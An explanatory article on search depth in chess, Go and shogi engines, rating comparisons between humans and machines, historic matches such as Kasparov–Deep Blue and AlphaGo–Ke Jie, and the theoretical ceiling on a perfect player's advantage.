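# Does a machine's advantage in chess, Go and shogi keep growing with search depth?

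## What is search depth, and how is a machine's advantage measured?

Chess, Go and shogi are two-player board games in which players take turns, both see the whole position, and chance plays no part. (Shogi is Japanese chess, in which a player may put captured pieces back on the board as his own.) Computer programs now beat the best human players at all three, largely by search. A program works through its moves, the opponent's replies and its own answers to those, then picks the move that leads to the best position it can force. More computing power lets it look further ahead, and so far that has generally meant stronger play. It is less clear whether a machine's advantage over people will keep growing for as long as its computing power does. Strong players with enough time to think might already come close to the best possible play, which would leave a machine little room to outplay them.

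### The game tree and minimax

Search depth is the number of plies that a person or program looks ahead. A ply is one move by one side, so a full move in chess, which is a move by White and a reply by Black, is two plies. Programmers treat the possible continuations of a game as a tree. The current position is the root, and each legal move is a branch to a new position, where the opponent's replies branch again. How fast the tree widens depends on the branching factor, the average number of legal moves in a position. *Neural Networks for Chess* (Klein, 2022) gives branching factors of about 35 for chess, 80 for shogi and 250 for Go.

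The basic way of choosing a move from such a tree is minimax. Shannon (1950) illustrated it in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* with a tree two plies deep. White has three moves, Black has three replies to each, and each of the nine resulting positions has a score, high if it favours White. Black will pick the reply with the lowest score. The lowest scores after White's three moves are +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first move, which guarantees at least +1. In a deeper tree, the program starts from the last ply and works back to the root, taking the minimum wherever Black is to move and the maximum wherever White is.

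The scores come from an evaluation function. A search that ran to the end of every game would need only three values, for a win, a draw and a loss. But Shannon estimated that chess has about 10^120 variations from the starting position, so a program has to stop early and estimate the score. His sample formula counted a queen as 9, a rook as 5, a bishop or knight as 3 and a pawn as 1, subtracted half a point for each badly placed pawn and added a tenth for each legal move. Most strong programs now use a neural network instead, trained on very large numbers of positions.

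Estimates go badly wrong in the middle of an exchange. In Klein's example, a search reaches its depth limit just as White's queen takes a knight. White is a knight up by piece count, but Black takes the queen on the next ply. Chess programs therefore search past the limit until no captures are left, and they extend other forcing lines too. A modern engine (a game-playing program without its screen and menus) that reports a depth of 30 plies has searched some lines much deeper than that and others less deeply.

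Deeper search can partly make up for weaker evaluation, and better evaluation for shallower search. Klein ran Rebel 8.0, a chess program from 1996, on a position from the 1997 match between the world champion Garry Kasparov and IBM's computer Deep Blue. At first Rebel strongly favored going after a pawn. After a few hours it switched to the quiet bishop move that Deep Blue had played and that Kasparov had thought beyond a machine. But Deep Blue lost a game in 1995 to Fritz, a program running on a home computer, despite having orders of magnitude more computing power. Klein attributes the loss to Deep Blue's evaluation function. One game is weak evidence, but a program that misjudges the positions at the end of its search will choose badly whether its search tree is large or small.

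### What another ply costs

Each ply multiplies the number of positions by the branching factor. Shannon took 30 legal moves as typical in chess, which makes about a billion positions after three moves by each side. At a million positions a second, a speed he called very optimistic, a machine would need more than 16 minutes for a single move. One further move by each side multiplies the work by about a thousand, and the 16 minutes become more than 11 days. With Klein's branching factors, the number of positions at the end of a full search grows like this:

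| Depth | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 plies | 1,225 | 6,400 | 62,500 |
| 4 plies | 1.5 million | 41 million | 3.9 billion |
| 6 plies | 1.8 billion | 262 billion | 244 trillion |

Alpha-beta search examines fewer positions than plain minimax and gets the same result. In Shannon's tree, suppose the program has calculated that White's first move is worth +1, and the first reply it tries to the second move scores −7. Black can hold White to −7 or worse, so the second move cannot beat the first, and the program can skip the two remaining replies. If the first reply it tries to the third move also rules that move out, the program scores five positions instead of nine. In a simple mating position searched three plies deep, Klein's small program visited 46,828 positions with plain minimax and 9,050 with alpha-beta.

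The saving depends on trying good moves early, which is why programmers put so much effort into move ordering. With perfect ordering, a search to an even depth d with b moves in every position has to evaluate only 2b^(d/2) − 1 positions at its final depth. For six plies of chess, that is about 86,000 instead of 1.8 billion. The work still grows exponentially, but each extra ply multiplies it by about 6 (the square root of 35) instead of 35. Doubling a program's computation therefore adds about a fifth of a ply under plain minimax and about two fifths under perfect alpha-beta. Stockfish, the leading open-source chess engine, uses alpha-beta but also drops or shortens many lines that merely look unpromising, so it searches deeper than these figures suggest, at some risk of missing a good move.

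People cope with the same explosion by ignoring nearly all of it. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess masters to think aloud about a position. In one session that Shannon reproduces, the master considered 44 positions in 16 variations, which were from one to nine plies deep. According to Shannon, world champions can work out combinations of 15 or 20 moves, but only along a few lines. A statement such as "the machine sees 30 plies and the grandmaster ten" therefore compares two quite different kinds of search.

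### Monte Carlo tree search

Alpha-beta search never worked well in Go because the tree is too wide and, for decades, nobody could write an evaluation function that was both fast and reasonably accurate. Counting stones helps little when a large group may turn out to be dead. Go programmers turned to Monte Carlo tree search, which builds its tree unevenly, spending most of its effort on the moves that have done best so far.

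Klein describes a cycle of four steps. The program walks down from the root to the edge of the tree it has built (selection), adds a new position there (expansion), plays random moves from that position until the game ends (simulation), and then updates the record of every position it passed through (back-propagation). If a position has averaged 0.40 over five visits and the sixth returns 0.10, its new average is (5 × 0.40 + 0.10) / 6 = 0.35. The selection rule favours moves with high averages but gives some weight to moves with few visits, in case the program has overlooked a good one. When time runs out, the program usually plays the move it has visited most.

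Random games are a crude test of a move. If only one precise reply refutes the move, few random games will include that reply, and such replies are common in chess. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo used neural networks to suggest moves and to evaluate positions alongside the random games. Later programs, including KataGo in Go and Leela Chess Zero in chess, dropped the random games and use only the network to evaluate positions. Depth in plies means little for such a program, because its tree may be forty plies deep in one place and two in another. Its users measure search by the number of simulations or visits per move, or by computing time.

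### From results to ratings

Chess players measure strength on a scale devised by the physicist Arpad Elo. If one player's rating is D points above another's, the stronger player's expected score, the average number of points per game with a draw as half a point, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

*Some comments on the Rating system*, from FIDE, the international chess federation, describes this formula as a close approximation to the conversion tables FIDE uses. The tables in the regulations of FIDE (2023) differ slightly from the formula at the upper end.

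| Rating gap | Expected score, formula | Expected score, FIDE's table | Points the weaker side takes in 100 games, by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 24 |
| 400 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 9 |
| 800 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1 |

The same expected score can come from different numbers of wins. Over 100 games, a score of 0.76 could mean 76 wins and 24 losses, or 52 wins and 48 draws. Results between very strong players tend to be closer to the second.

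The rating scale is least reliable where the gaps are widest. *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule* (Friedel, 2025) quotes the statistician Jeff Sonas, who looked at 199 games between players rated 2600 to 2799 and opponents rated below 2000. The favourites scored 96.5%. FIDE's table gives 98% for a gap of just over 600 points, the smallest possible in this sample, and most of the gaps must have been larger. The sample is small and the shortfall is only a few half-points, but very weak players may do slightly better than their ratings predict.

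Ratings also depend on the time control, the thinking time the rules allow. Blitz games give each player a few minutes, classical games give hours, and in correspondence chess a player may take days over one move. FIDE's 2023 regulations required classical rated games involving anyone rated 2400 or higher to give each player at least two hours, assuming a game of 60 moves.

### Why 3600 against 2800 is a rough comparison

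The best human chess players are rated around 2800 and the best engines above 3500 on the engine lists, but the gap between these numbers does not reliably measure the engines' advantage. The Elo formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to everyone on a list would not change the predicted results. Two lists share a scale only if enough games connect them, and FIDE does not rate games against computers.

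Games between computers yield only relative ratings, so the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) used several hundred serious tournament games between computers and people to set the level of its rating list, according to its FAQ. The SSDF lowered the list several times in the 1980s and again by 100 points in 2000, because the top ratings had drifted too high compared with humans, according to the Chessprogramming wiki.

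Later lists have the opposite problem with weaker engines. In *which is more realistic in human terms, ccrl or cegt?*, a July 2020 thread on a programmers' forum, Larry Kaufman, a developer of the engine Komodo, noted that the two main engine lists roughly agree near 3500 but differ by 200 to 250 points for engines at the level of strong amateurs. In the same thread Ed Schröder, who wrote Rebel, recalled that one of its versions had drawn a four-game match in 2001 with Loek van Wely, then rated 2714. The two lists rated that version 2379 and 2543. Four games are weak evidence of its strength, but a discrepancy that large is a reason not to read engine ratings as human ones.

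There is little to check the highest engine ratings against. The best single-processor engine on one of these lists rose from 2921 in 2006 to 3506 in 2021, according to rebel13.nl's *ELO progression measured by year*. It gained those points in games between engines, typically played at 40 moves in 15 minutes, which is far faster than classical chess. Ratings from a shared pool of opponents on a public website don't provide a reliable check either. The Computer Chess Index (2026) lists the engine Reckless at 3517 on its own scale and at roughly 2740 to 2890 on the website Lichess, and warns that the two are not directly comparable.

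Taken literally, ratings of 3600 for the machine and 2800 for the human mean that the human would score one point in a hundred games. If the true gap were 600, the human would score three points, and if it were 1,000, about a third of a point. Humans and machines have played too few serious games to tell which gap is right.

### Four measures of advantage

A rating gap has no upper limit. If each year's new engine gains 50 points on its predecessor, the calculated gap to a human champion will grow even if no human plays. Expected score cannot exceed 1, so a program that already wins every game against a person may seem to have stopped improving when it is still getting stronger.

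An advantage can also be measured by handicap. The stronger side gives up material or moves, or in Go lets the weaker side place extra stones before play begins, and the measure is the largest handicap that still leaves an even match. Go players have long used this method. The European Go Federation counts 100 rating points as one grade and accepts games in which handicap stones give both players the same chance of winning. Go rating points are not equivalent to chess rating points. An older version of the Go system, described by the European Go Database, gave a near-beginner about a 40% chance of beating an opponent 100 points stronger, but a top amateur only 20%. The chess formula gives 36% at every level.

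The last measure is the ratio of thinking time at which a person and a machine score equally. The person might get an hour or a day per move, and the machine a second or a hundredth of a second. This measure relates most closely to search, because it compares what each side gains from thinking longer. Such a ratio may not exist if a person cannot reach an even score however long they think.

Whether a machine's advantage keeps growing depends on two things. The first is whether a program's strength keeps rising as it searches more, or whether each doubling of computation adds less than the one before. The second is whether people with unlimited time already play so well that more search would hardly help. No program can do better than perfect play, which never turns a won position into a draw or loss, or a drawn position into a loss. If strong players with plenty of time come close to perfect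 play, extra hardware will add little to a program's advantage over them, even if the program beats them easily at blitz. If programs level off far above these players, the advantage will remain large after it stops growing.

With literally unlimited time, the human disadvantage disappears by definition. Shannon pointed out that the designer of a chess program could in principle calculate all its moves by hand, and so play exactly as well as the machine. At one position a minute, the 9,050 positions in Klein's three-ply search would take the designer more than six days without sleep. The useful comparison is therefore with people who have hours or days for a move and think the way people do.

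## Who has won when people and machines played on equal terms?

Machines overtook the best human chess players between 1997 and 2006, and the best Go and shogi players by 2017. In the decisive matches each player had hours to think, so the machines' advantage was not limited to fast games.

### Chess, 1996 to 2006

Chess programs became strong at fast time controls first. In 1994 the program Chess Genius knocked Kasparov out of a rapid tournament, two years before any machine beat a reigning champion in a classical game. In 1998 Rebel 10 beat Viswanathan Anand, then ranked second in the world, by 5–3. Rebel won the four blitz games 3–1 and the two games at 15 minutes a side 1½–½, but Anand won the two classical games 1½–½.

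From the start, IBM aimed to win at slow chess. *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) describes the task as beating the world champion under regulation time control, no faster than three minutes a move. The results of the main classical matches between a top player and a machine are below, with the human's points first.

| Match | Score | Time control | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
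| Kasparov–Deep Blue, February 1996 | 4–2 | Classical | 100 million positions a second |
| Kasparov–Deep Blue, May 1997 | 2½–3½ | Classical | 200 million positions a second |
| Kramnik–Deep Fritz, October 2002 | 4–4 | 40 moves in 2 hours, then more time | Eight processors, about 3 million positions a second |
| Kasparov–Deep Junior, January–February 2003 | 3–3 | 40 moves in 2 hours, then more time | 3 million positions a second |
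| Kasparov–X3D Fritz, November 2003 | 2–2 | Classical | Commercially available computer |
| Adams–Hydra, June 2005 | ½–5½ | Classical | 64 processors and custom chess hardware |
| Kramnik–Deep Fritz, November–December 2006 | 2–4 | Classical | 8 million positions a second |

FIDE's *Kasparov vs Deep Junior* lists the time limit for each player as two hours for the first 40 moves, an hour for the next 20 and half an hour for the rest of the game, a maximum of three and a half hours.

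The early matches were very close, and two resignations affected them. In the second game of 1997, Kasparov resigned a position in which, according to analysis published soon afterwards, he could have forced a draw by checking the white king endlessly. Vladimir Kramnik, who had taken the world title from Kasparov in 2000, played Fritz in Bahrain in 2002. According to *Fritz Defends to Draw Game 8 and the Match!* (2002), published by Fritz's maker, ChessBase, he resigned the sixth game in a position he could have defended. If those two games had been drawn and nothing else had changed, the 1997 match would have ended 3–3 and Kramnik would have won in Bahrain by 4½–3½.

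The terms differed from match to match. In 1997 IBM refused to show Kasparov Deep Blue's recent games, and its team could modify the program between games. Kramnik had a copy of Fritz to practise against for several months, and if a game went past 56 moves he could adjourn overnight and analyse the position with the program's help. His 4–4 draw doesn't show that people had regained ground since 1997, because he had better conditions than Kasparov and Fritz ran on far weaker hardware than Deep Blue.

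From 2004 the results clearly favoured the machines. In a team event in Bilbao that October, three programs beat Ruslan Ponomariov, Veselin Topalov and Sergey Karjakin 8½–3½. In June 2005 Hydra, a dedicated chess machine, decisively beat Michael Adams, the world number seven. The programs won a second Bilbao event 8–4 that November. Ponomariov's win over Fritz at that event, on 21 November, is the last known human win against a top program under normal tournament conditions.

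The Elo formula gives a rough estimate of the change. In the four matches from 1997 to 2003, the machines scored 12½ points out of 24, which corresponds to a lead of about 15 rating points. In the four events from 2004 to 2006, they scored 26 out of 36 and lost only two games. That corresponds to a lead of about 165 points, although with so few games anything from roughly 90 to 270 is plausible. These are averages over a mixed field, since the programs and their opponents changed from event to event. Even the later lead is far below the 800 points one would get from a naive reading of today's rating lists.

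### Playing beyond the program's horizon

For about a decade, strong players had a method for beating programs that calculated better than they did. They aimed for closed positions, where the pawns block each other and captures are rare, and for plans of quiet moves. A program that searches 14 plies can see a threat that takes seven moves by each side, but it may miss one that takes ten. If its evaluation function doesn't score the preparations for such a threat, the moves it considers all get similar scores, and it moves its pieces aimlessly while the opponent improves their position. The programs rarely went wrong in open positions, where most threats mature within a few moves.

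Deep Blue typically looked six to eight full moves ahead, and more than twenty in some lines. In the last game of the 1996 match, Kasparov gradually took space while Deep Blue did almost nothing to improve its position. By the end, its pieces were stuck in a corner and it had hardly anything left to move except its king.

The third game in Bahrain illustrates the method. Fritz had White and got the better opening. Kramnik exchanged queens on move 9, which left him with two pairs of doubled pawns. Fewer pieces mean fewer legal moves and let a computer search deeper, but White could exploit the doubled pawns only by long manoeuvring, which Kramnik expected Fritz to do badly, according to Time (2002). Over the next eight moves the pawns on two files became locked against each other. On move 18 Kramnik thought for more than half an hour and then moved a knight to trade it for a bishop. ChessBase's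 *Kramnik Fights Back to Win Game 3, Leads 2.5-0.5* (2002) reports that he knew he was winning after Fritz's next move, a small pawn advance.

Kramnik did not win a pawn until move 28, which was 38 plies after the queens had come off and 19 plies after he had judged the game won. Four years later, on a faster computer, Deep Fritz searched 17 or 18 plies on average in positions with many pieces on the board, so in 2002 it could not have come close to calculating the consequences of the queen exchange. Kramnik can't have calculated 38 plies either. He judged which pawns would become weak, so he beat Fritz on evaluation, with a plan too long for its search to make up the difference. Afterwards he said that many of his ideas had been "too abstract" for the computer.

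The second game had shown the same weakness more obviously. On move 12 Fritz moved a developed bishop back to its starting square, which even a beginner would be reluctant to do. ChessBase's *Kramnik Squeezes the Machine to Win Game 2* (2002) explains that Fritz's search predicted Kramnik would retreat a knight, after which both sides would repeat moves and draw. Minimax assumes that the opponent scores positions the same way as the program. Fritz scored the position as even, but Kramnik thought he stood better, so he played on and won.

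The method stopped working in the second half of the match. Fritz's team used the two rest days after game four to change its openings so that the queens stayed on the board. They had frozen the program's code before the match, so they had not reprogrammed Fritz to search deeper, but it now reached positions that suited its search better. ChessBase's *SHOCKER! Iceman Kramnik loses game 5* (2002) reports that in game five Kramnik was under pressure, with 15 minutes left for six moves, and blundered away a piece. In game six he sacrificed a knight for an attack, the kind of fight in which programs defend best.

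Kramnik got another closed position in game seven. ChessBase's *News flash* (2002) reports that the Fritz programmer Frans Morsch called this sort of position "our worst fear". For several moves Fritz did nothing useful while Kramnik massed his pieces. On move 24, Fritz pushed a pawn in the centre of the action and opened up the position before the attack was ready. Kramnik's plan had been slightly too slow, and he settled for a draw. A slow plan works only if the opponent stays passive long enough, and a program can disrupt the plan without understanding it.

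For a while, people could still beat machines by keeping the position closed. In November 2003 Kasparov locked the queenside by move 8 of his third game against X3D Fritz and won easily. The grandmaster Karsten Mueller (2003) thought Fritz might already have made the losing mistake with the pawn move that allowed this, because it did not understand the resulting position "at all". But by 2006 the method mostly produced draws. Kramnik steered the first five games in Bonn towards quiet positional play, drew four and lost the other when he overlooked a mate in one. In the last game he needed a win, chose a sharper opening and lost badly. Neural networks have since removed much of the weakness that the method relied on, because they score slow positional advantages far better than the old hand-written formulas did.

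### Go and shogi

Machines overtook people in Go over about eighteen months. The results below are from AlphaGo's matches on equal terms, again with the human's points first. After using up their main time, Go players must make each move within a fixed number of seconds, with a few chances to overrun.

| AlphaGo's opponent | Score | Time for each player | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan Hui, October 2015 | 0–5 | 1 hour, then 30 seconds a move | 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips |
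| Lee Sedol, March 2016 | 1–4 | 2 hours, then 60 seconds a move | 48 of Google's AI chips |
| Leading professionals online, December 2016–January 2017 | 0–60 | Mostly 20 or 30 seconds a move | One machine with four such chips |
| Ke Jie, May 2017 | 0–3 | 3 hours, then 60 seconds a move | One machine with four such chips |

Fan Hui was the European champion, a professional but far from the world's best. He also played five informal games against AlphaGo, with no main time and only 30 seconds a move, and won two of them. Those were his only wins. If people lost mainly for lack of time, one would expect him to have done better in the slower games, but five games are too few to support a firm conclusion.

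Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of his generation, won his single game with a surprising move in the middle of the board, the 78th of game four. DeepMind said afterwards that AlphaGo's network had put the chance of a person playing it at about one in ten thousand. Monte Carlo tree search spends little effort on moves that look so unlikely, and AlphaGo's next moves were poor. Lee had found roughly the reverse of the weakness Kramnik used, a tactical shot instead of a slow plan. (People have since beaten KataGo in level games too, by steering it into a blind spot.)

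The 60 online wins came at speeds that favour a machine, so haste could have explained them if AlphaGo had not also beaten Ke Jie in slower games. Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, had three hours for each of the three games and lost them all, the first by half a point. That margin is little evidence of how close he came, because AlphaGo chose moves to maximise its chance of winning, regardless of the size of the win. In the same week, five leading Chinese professionals consulted with one another in a game against AlphaGo and also lost.

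Most of the record in shogi comes from the Denosen, a series of public matches between professionals and programs that the Japanese internet company Dwango sponsored. In the first game, in January 2012, the program Bonkras beat Kunio Yonenaga, a retired former champion, with three hours for each side. Active professionals played the programs in later editions.

| Denosen | Score | Time for each player | Hardware |
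|---|---|---|---|
| Five professionals, March–April 2013 | 1½–3½ | 4 hours | Varied, up to a cluster of over 600 computers |
| Five professionals, March–April 2014 | 1–4 | 5 hours | Identical desktop computers |
| Five professionals, March–April 2015 | 3–2 | 5 hours | Identical desktop computers |
| Takayuki Yamasaki–Ponanza, April–May 2016 | 0–2 | 8 hours, over two days | Desktop computer |
| Amahiko Sato–Ponanza, April–May 2017 | 0–2 | 5 hours | Desktop computer |

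The human win in 2015 owed a good deal to anti-computer play. The professionals had practised against copies of the programs, and the organisers did not let the programmers make changes afterwards. Chikara Akutsu used a known trap in which the program AWAKE dropped a bishop deep in his territory, where he could later capture it. AWAKE's programmer resigned after 21 moves. In another game Takuya Nagase declined to promote his bishop, which is so rarely sensible that the program Selene had no proper code for it. Selene failed to answer the check that followed and forfeited. Nagase probably had the better position anyway, but neither game is much evidence of how the two sides compared in ordinary play.

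Two years later, Sato lost both games to Ponanza while he held the title of Meijin, the oldest in professional shogi. He was the first reigning Meijin to play a program in a public match of this kind.

### How much of it was speed?

Machines examine far more positions than people do. *A Gamut of Games* (Schaeffer, 2001) puts Deep Blue at 200 million positions a second and a person at two. At those rates, in three minutes spent on one move, Deep Blue examines 36 billion positions and a person examines 360. The person would need about 570 years to examine as many. Kasparov still won games against Deep Blue, so he was clearly much better at choosing which positions to examine.

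Raw speed does not explain the order of events either. Deep Fritz beat Kramnik in 2006 by a wider margin than Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov, at one twenty-fifth of Deep Blue's speed. In Bilbao in 2004, Hydra ran on 16 processors and Fritz on a notebook computer, and each scored 3½ out of 4. In 2009 a chess engine on a mobile phone won a tournament in Buenos Aires with nine wins and a draw while searching fewer than 20,000 positions a second. Its opponents were much weaker than Kasparov, so the result does not prove that it was stronger than Deep Blue, but such strong play on a phone is hard to explain without large improvements in evaluation and in the choice of lines to search. DeepMind reported that AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions against Fan Hui than Deep Blue had against Kasparov.

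Results from long games are better evidence about people. If machines won only because they think faster, strong players should have held their own when they had several hours for a game. In chess they did until about 2003, but after that they lost at classical time controls too. In shogi, Yamasaki had eight hours for each game, spread over two days, and lost both games.

None of these matches gave the human unlimited time, though. Kramnik's right to adjourn overnight in Bahrain came nearest, but he could have used a computer during the adjournment, so it would have been a poor test of unaided thought. More time might have prevented some of the decisive mistakes, most obviously Kramnik's blunder in game five in Bahrain, when he had two and a half minutes left per move. It is less likely to have prevented his oversight in 2006, because a strong player normally spots a mate in one within seconds.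 Fatigue and nerves also play a part over a long match. Kasparov offered a draw from a decent position in the last game against Deep Junior because, he said, he feared blundering.

### Why level matches stopped

Sponsors had paid for contests whose outcome was in doubt. Kramnik received 500,000 euros for playing in Bonn and would have received another 500,000 for winning. After his defeat, Monty Newborn, a computer scientist who had worked on chess programs for decades, said that the science was done. From 2007 the makers of the engine Rybka instead arranged matches in which it gave grandmasters a handicap. DeepMind withdrew AlphaGo from competition after the match with Ke Jie, and the Denosen ended after Sato's defeat.

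A one-sided result in a short match is weaker evidence of greater strength than it looks. In a game without draws, a player will beat an equally strong opponent 3–0 in one of every eight three-game matches, on average, and 2–0 in one of every four two-game matches. The evidence that AlphaGo was stronger than Ke Jie, or Ponanza than Sato, therefore comes mostly from their other results.

Long winning streaks suggest only a minimum for a program's lead over its opponents. A program that wins 95% of its games will win 60 in a row about one time in twenty, so AlphaGo's online streak suggests a lead of at least 500 points by the chess rating formula. A program with a lead of 1,200 points would probably have scored 60–0 as well, and if DeepMind had then doubled the program's computing power ten times, another 60 games against the same people would have shown no improvement.

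## Is there a ceiling on how far a machine can outplay a person?

There is a ceiling, and its height depends on how often the person makes a losing mistake. No amount of search lets a program force a win from a drawn position. It can only create difficult positions, and it wins only if its opponent makes a losing mistake. Beginners make so many that the ceiling hardly matters, but even a perfect player would lead by only 17 rating points against someone who makes a losing mistake in one game out of twenty.

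### Every position has a fixed value

In any game that has no chance or hidden information and must eventually end, each position is a win for one side or a draw, no matter who is playing. Backward induction, which is minimax without a depth limit, proves this. The rules determine the result of each position where the game is over. One ply earlier, the side to move has a won position if any of its moves wins, a drawn position if its best move draws, and a lost position if every move loses. Those results determine the results one ply before them, and so on back to the start of the game.

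Game theorists call the result Zermelo's theorem, after the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who published a paper on chess in 1913. Schwalbe and Walker (1997), in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory*, translated the paper and found that most modern accounts misdescribe it. Zermelo did not use backward induction. He used sets of continuations to define a winning position without reference to how well people play. White is winning if some set of continuations includes an answer to every move Black might choose and every continuation in it ends in a White win. If no such set exists but White can put off defeat forever, the position is a draw. Otherwise Black is winning.

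Zermelo was more interested in how long a forced win could take. He claimed that it never takes more moves than the game has positions, because a player who reached the same position twice could have played the later, winning moves the first time. Dénes König found a gap in this proof, and László Kalmár soon closed it. Kalmár also clearly stated what people now call Zermelo's theorem. *On Zermelo's theorem* (Amir and Evstigneev, 2017) gives a version for all two-player games with complete information, alternating moves and a finite number of stages.

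The theorem does not determine which value the starting position has. Zermelo left that question open for chess and remarked that an exact answer would mean chess was no longer a game. Most experts believe chess is a draw with perfect play, though nobody has proved it. Nearly all top-level correspondence games now end in draws. Go usually has no draws, because White receives a fractional number of points, called komi, for moving second. One colour must therefore win with perfect play.

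### The most a perfect player can score

Suppose that chess is a draw. Let p be the probability that, at some point in a game, the opponent makes a decisive error, a move that turns a position they could have held into a loss. A perfect player wins all those games, since it never lets a won position slip, and draws the rest. Its expected score is

E = p × 1 + (1 − p) × ½ = (1 + p)/2.

The same formula holds for Go with a fractional komi, but for a different reason. The perfect player always wins when it has the colour that wins with correct play. With the other colour, it wins only if the opponent makes a mistake that gives up the win, which happens with probability p. Its average score over equal numbers of games with each colour is therefore (1 + p)/2. If chess turned out to be a win for White, an opponent playing White might make a mistake that only turns the win into a draw, so the perfect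 player would score at most (1 + p)/2.

An imperfect machine cannot exceed this limit by taking risks, because it too cannot win a game that its opponent could have held unless the opponent makes a losing mistake. But a machine can influence p, because many moves may preserve a draw and some of them give the opponent much harder problems than others. *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris* (2014) describes a perfect program that steers towards draws that a fallible opponent will struggle to hold. The highest p that any perfect player could provoke therefore sets the ceiling on a machine's advantage over a person.

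In rating points, the largest possible gap is

D = 400 × log₁₀((1 + p)/(1 − p)).

If a person makes 40 moves in a game, each with the same chance e of a decisive error, then p = 1 − (1 − e)^40. The last column gives the gap if the game lasts 120 moves instead.

| Decisive-error rate per move | Chance of at least one in 40 moves | Perfect player's expected score | Largest rating gap, 40 moves | Largest rating gap, 120 moves |
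|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4% | 0.52 | 14 | 39 |
| 1% | 33% | 0.67 | 120 | 302 |
| 5% | 87% | 0.94 | 465 | 1,190 |

Long games raise the ceiling because a single mistake by the person is enough for a perfect player to win. Once the person is almost certain to make a mistake somewhere, each extra move raises the ceiling by about the same amount, roughly nine points at a 5% error rate, and this continues without limit. In an extreme case, where a person picks at random among 35 legal moves, only one of which holds the draw, for 40 moves, the formula gives a ceiling of nearly 25,000 points. Most positions are much more forgiving, but a machine's possible advantage over a beginner is still practically unlimited.

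The per-move figures assume that errors are independent and equally likely throughout the game. In practice, most of the risk comes from a few critical positions, and players rarely err on obvious moves such as recapturing a queen. A person who keeps the position simple may face only five or six hard decisions in 40 moves. The bound doesn't need these assumptions, because it uses only the chance of a decisive error in the whole game.

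One can also use the bound in reverse to estimate how often people made decisive errors (p) from a machine's score (E), since p must be at least 2E − 1. In the four chess events of 2004 to 2006, the machines scored 26 points out of 36. If that score reflects their true strength, their grandmaster opponents made decisive errors in at least 44% of the games they could have held, or about 1.5% of moves in a 40-move game. AlphaGo's 60 straight wins in fast online games suggest a true score of at least 95%, which implies decisive errors in at least 90% of such games. These error rates are minimums because an imperfect machine will miss some chances.

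### Checkers and Othello

In checkers, a program has reached the ceiling. Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) proved in *Checkers Is Solved* that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. They worked backwards from the end of the game through all 39 trillion positions with ten pieces or fewer, recording each as a win, a loss or a draw. Then they searched forwards from the opening, using roughly 10^14 computations, until they could prove the result for the starting position. The project began in 1989 and paused for several years while the team waited for faster computers.

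Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 positions, but the proof needed only a small part of them because alpha-beta search let the team skip lines that could not change the result. They had to solve only 19 of the roughly 300 possible three-move openings. The finished program, a version of the University of Alberta's Chinook, cannot lose, though Schaeffer says in Discover's *The Next Jump in Artificial Intelligence* that a person who played perfectly could draw.

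Marion Tinsley, the American champion, came close to that before the proof existed. Schaeffer (1996), in *Marion Tinsley*, counts seven losses in the last 45 years of Tinsley's life, over thousands of games including exhibitions and casual play. Two of the seven came against Chinook in their 1992 match in London, which Tinsley won with four wins and 33 draws. Sources disagree about the earlier losses. *CHINOOK* (1996) also gives five, but the 2007 paper gives only three between 1950 and 1991. In 1994 Tinsley drew six more games with Chinook before illness forced him to withdraw.

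Tinsley lost two of 39 games, which makes p about 5%. From that, a rough estimate is that a perfect player could have led him by 18 points. With so few games, anything from 2 to 60 points is plausible, but even 60 is a small lead. Chinook may also have missed some of his mistakes, and a stronger program might have provoked more. Schaeffer and his colleagues wrote that Chinook was much stronger than every human player by 1996 and that faster processors had widened the gap since. Against someone who played like Tinsley, though, the gap could not have widened much, because most games would still have been draws.

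Tinsley also judged at least one position better than Chinook's search did. In a 1990 game, he told Schaeffer "You're going to regret that" right after Chinook's tenth move. The program was searching twenty moves ahead and rated its own position as better. It lost, and Schaeffer says it would have had to search sixty moves ahead to see the mistake. Tinsley had studied checkers intensively for decades, and he said he chose his moves by simply knowing the right one.

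*Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) reports that Othello is also a draw with perfect play. Takizawa used a modified version of the Othello program Edax to solve 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares, enough to prove the value of the starting position. The game has about 10^28 possible positions, and the computer searched about 1.5 × 10^18. Human experts had already expected a draw, but they couldn't necessarily hold one against a machine. In 1997 the world champion, Takeshi Murakami, lost 6–0 to the program Logistello. Six straight losses are unlikely unless p is above about 60%, which puts the ceiling at 245 points or more. The ceiling can therefore differ greatly between two games that are both draws with perfect play.

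Neither proof quite gives the perfect player in the formula. Checkers and Othello are "weakly solved", meaning that a program has a strategy that guarantees the correct result from the starting position. A game is strongly solved only when the value of every position is known. Takizawa warns that his program may fail to exploit an opponent's blunder, and the checkers proof doesn't always contain the winning line either. Such a program will never score below one half, but it may not reach (1 + p)/2. Takizawa suggests the name "semi-strong" for a solution that always finds the best move.

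Programs have also reached perfect play in Hex on small boards, but perfect play in chess is probably a long way off. Schaeffer and colleagues estimated that chess has between 10^40 and 10^50 positions, roughly the square of the number in checkers, and expected it to stay unsolved for a long time without new technology. Takizawa thinks chess might be the next major game to be solved, but says this may take theoretical breakthroughs as well as faster computers.

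### Levels of skill

Games differ in how much room they leave for skill. One measure of this is how many players fit between a beginner and the best player if each beats the next at least 60% of the time. A 60% win rate corresponds to a gap of about 70 points under the Elo formula. *Depth, balancing, and limits of the Elo model* (Cauwet, Teytaud and colleagues, 2015) collects minimum estimates of this number for different games from rating scales and earlier work.

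| Game | Skill levels, at least |
|---|---|
| Go | 40 |
| Chess | 16 |
| Chinese chess | 14 |
| Shogi | 11 |
| Checkers | 8 |
| Backgammon | 4 |
| Poker | 1 |

The low figure for checkers fits Tinsley's record, and the high figure for Go fits its long games and large board. But the numbers are rough. For Go on a small 9×9 board, Cauwet and colleagues convert a range of about 2,200 rating points into 14 levels, but their formula gives 32. For chess players from a beginner rated 800 to a champion rated 2800, the same formula gives 29 levels, not 16. Shogi's position below chess may reflect the available ratings more than the games themselves.

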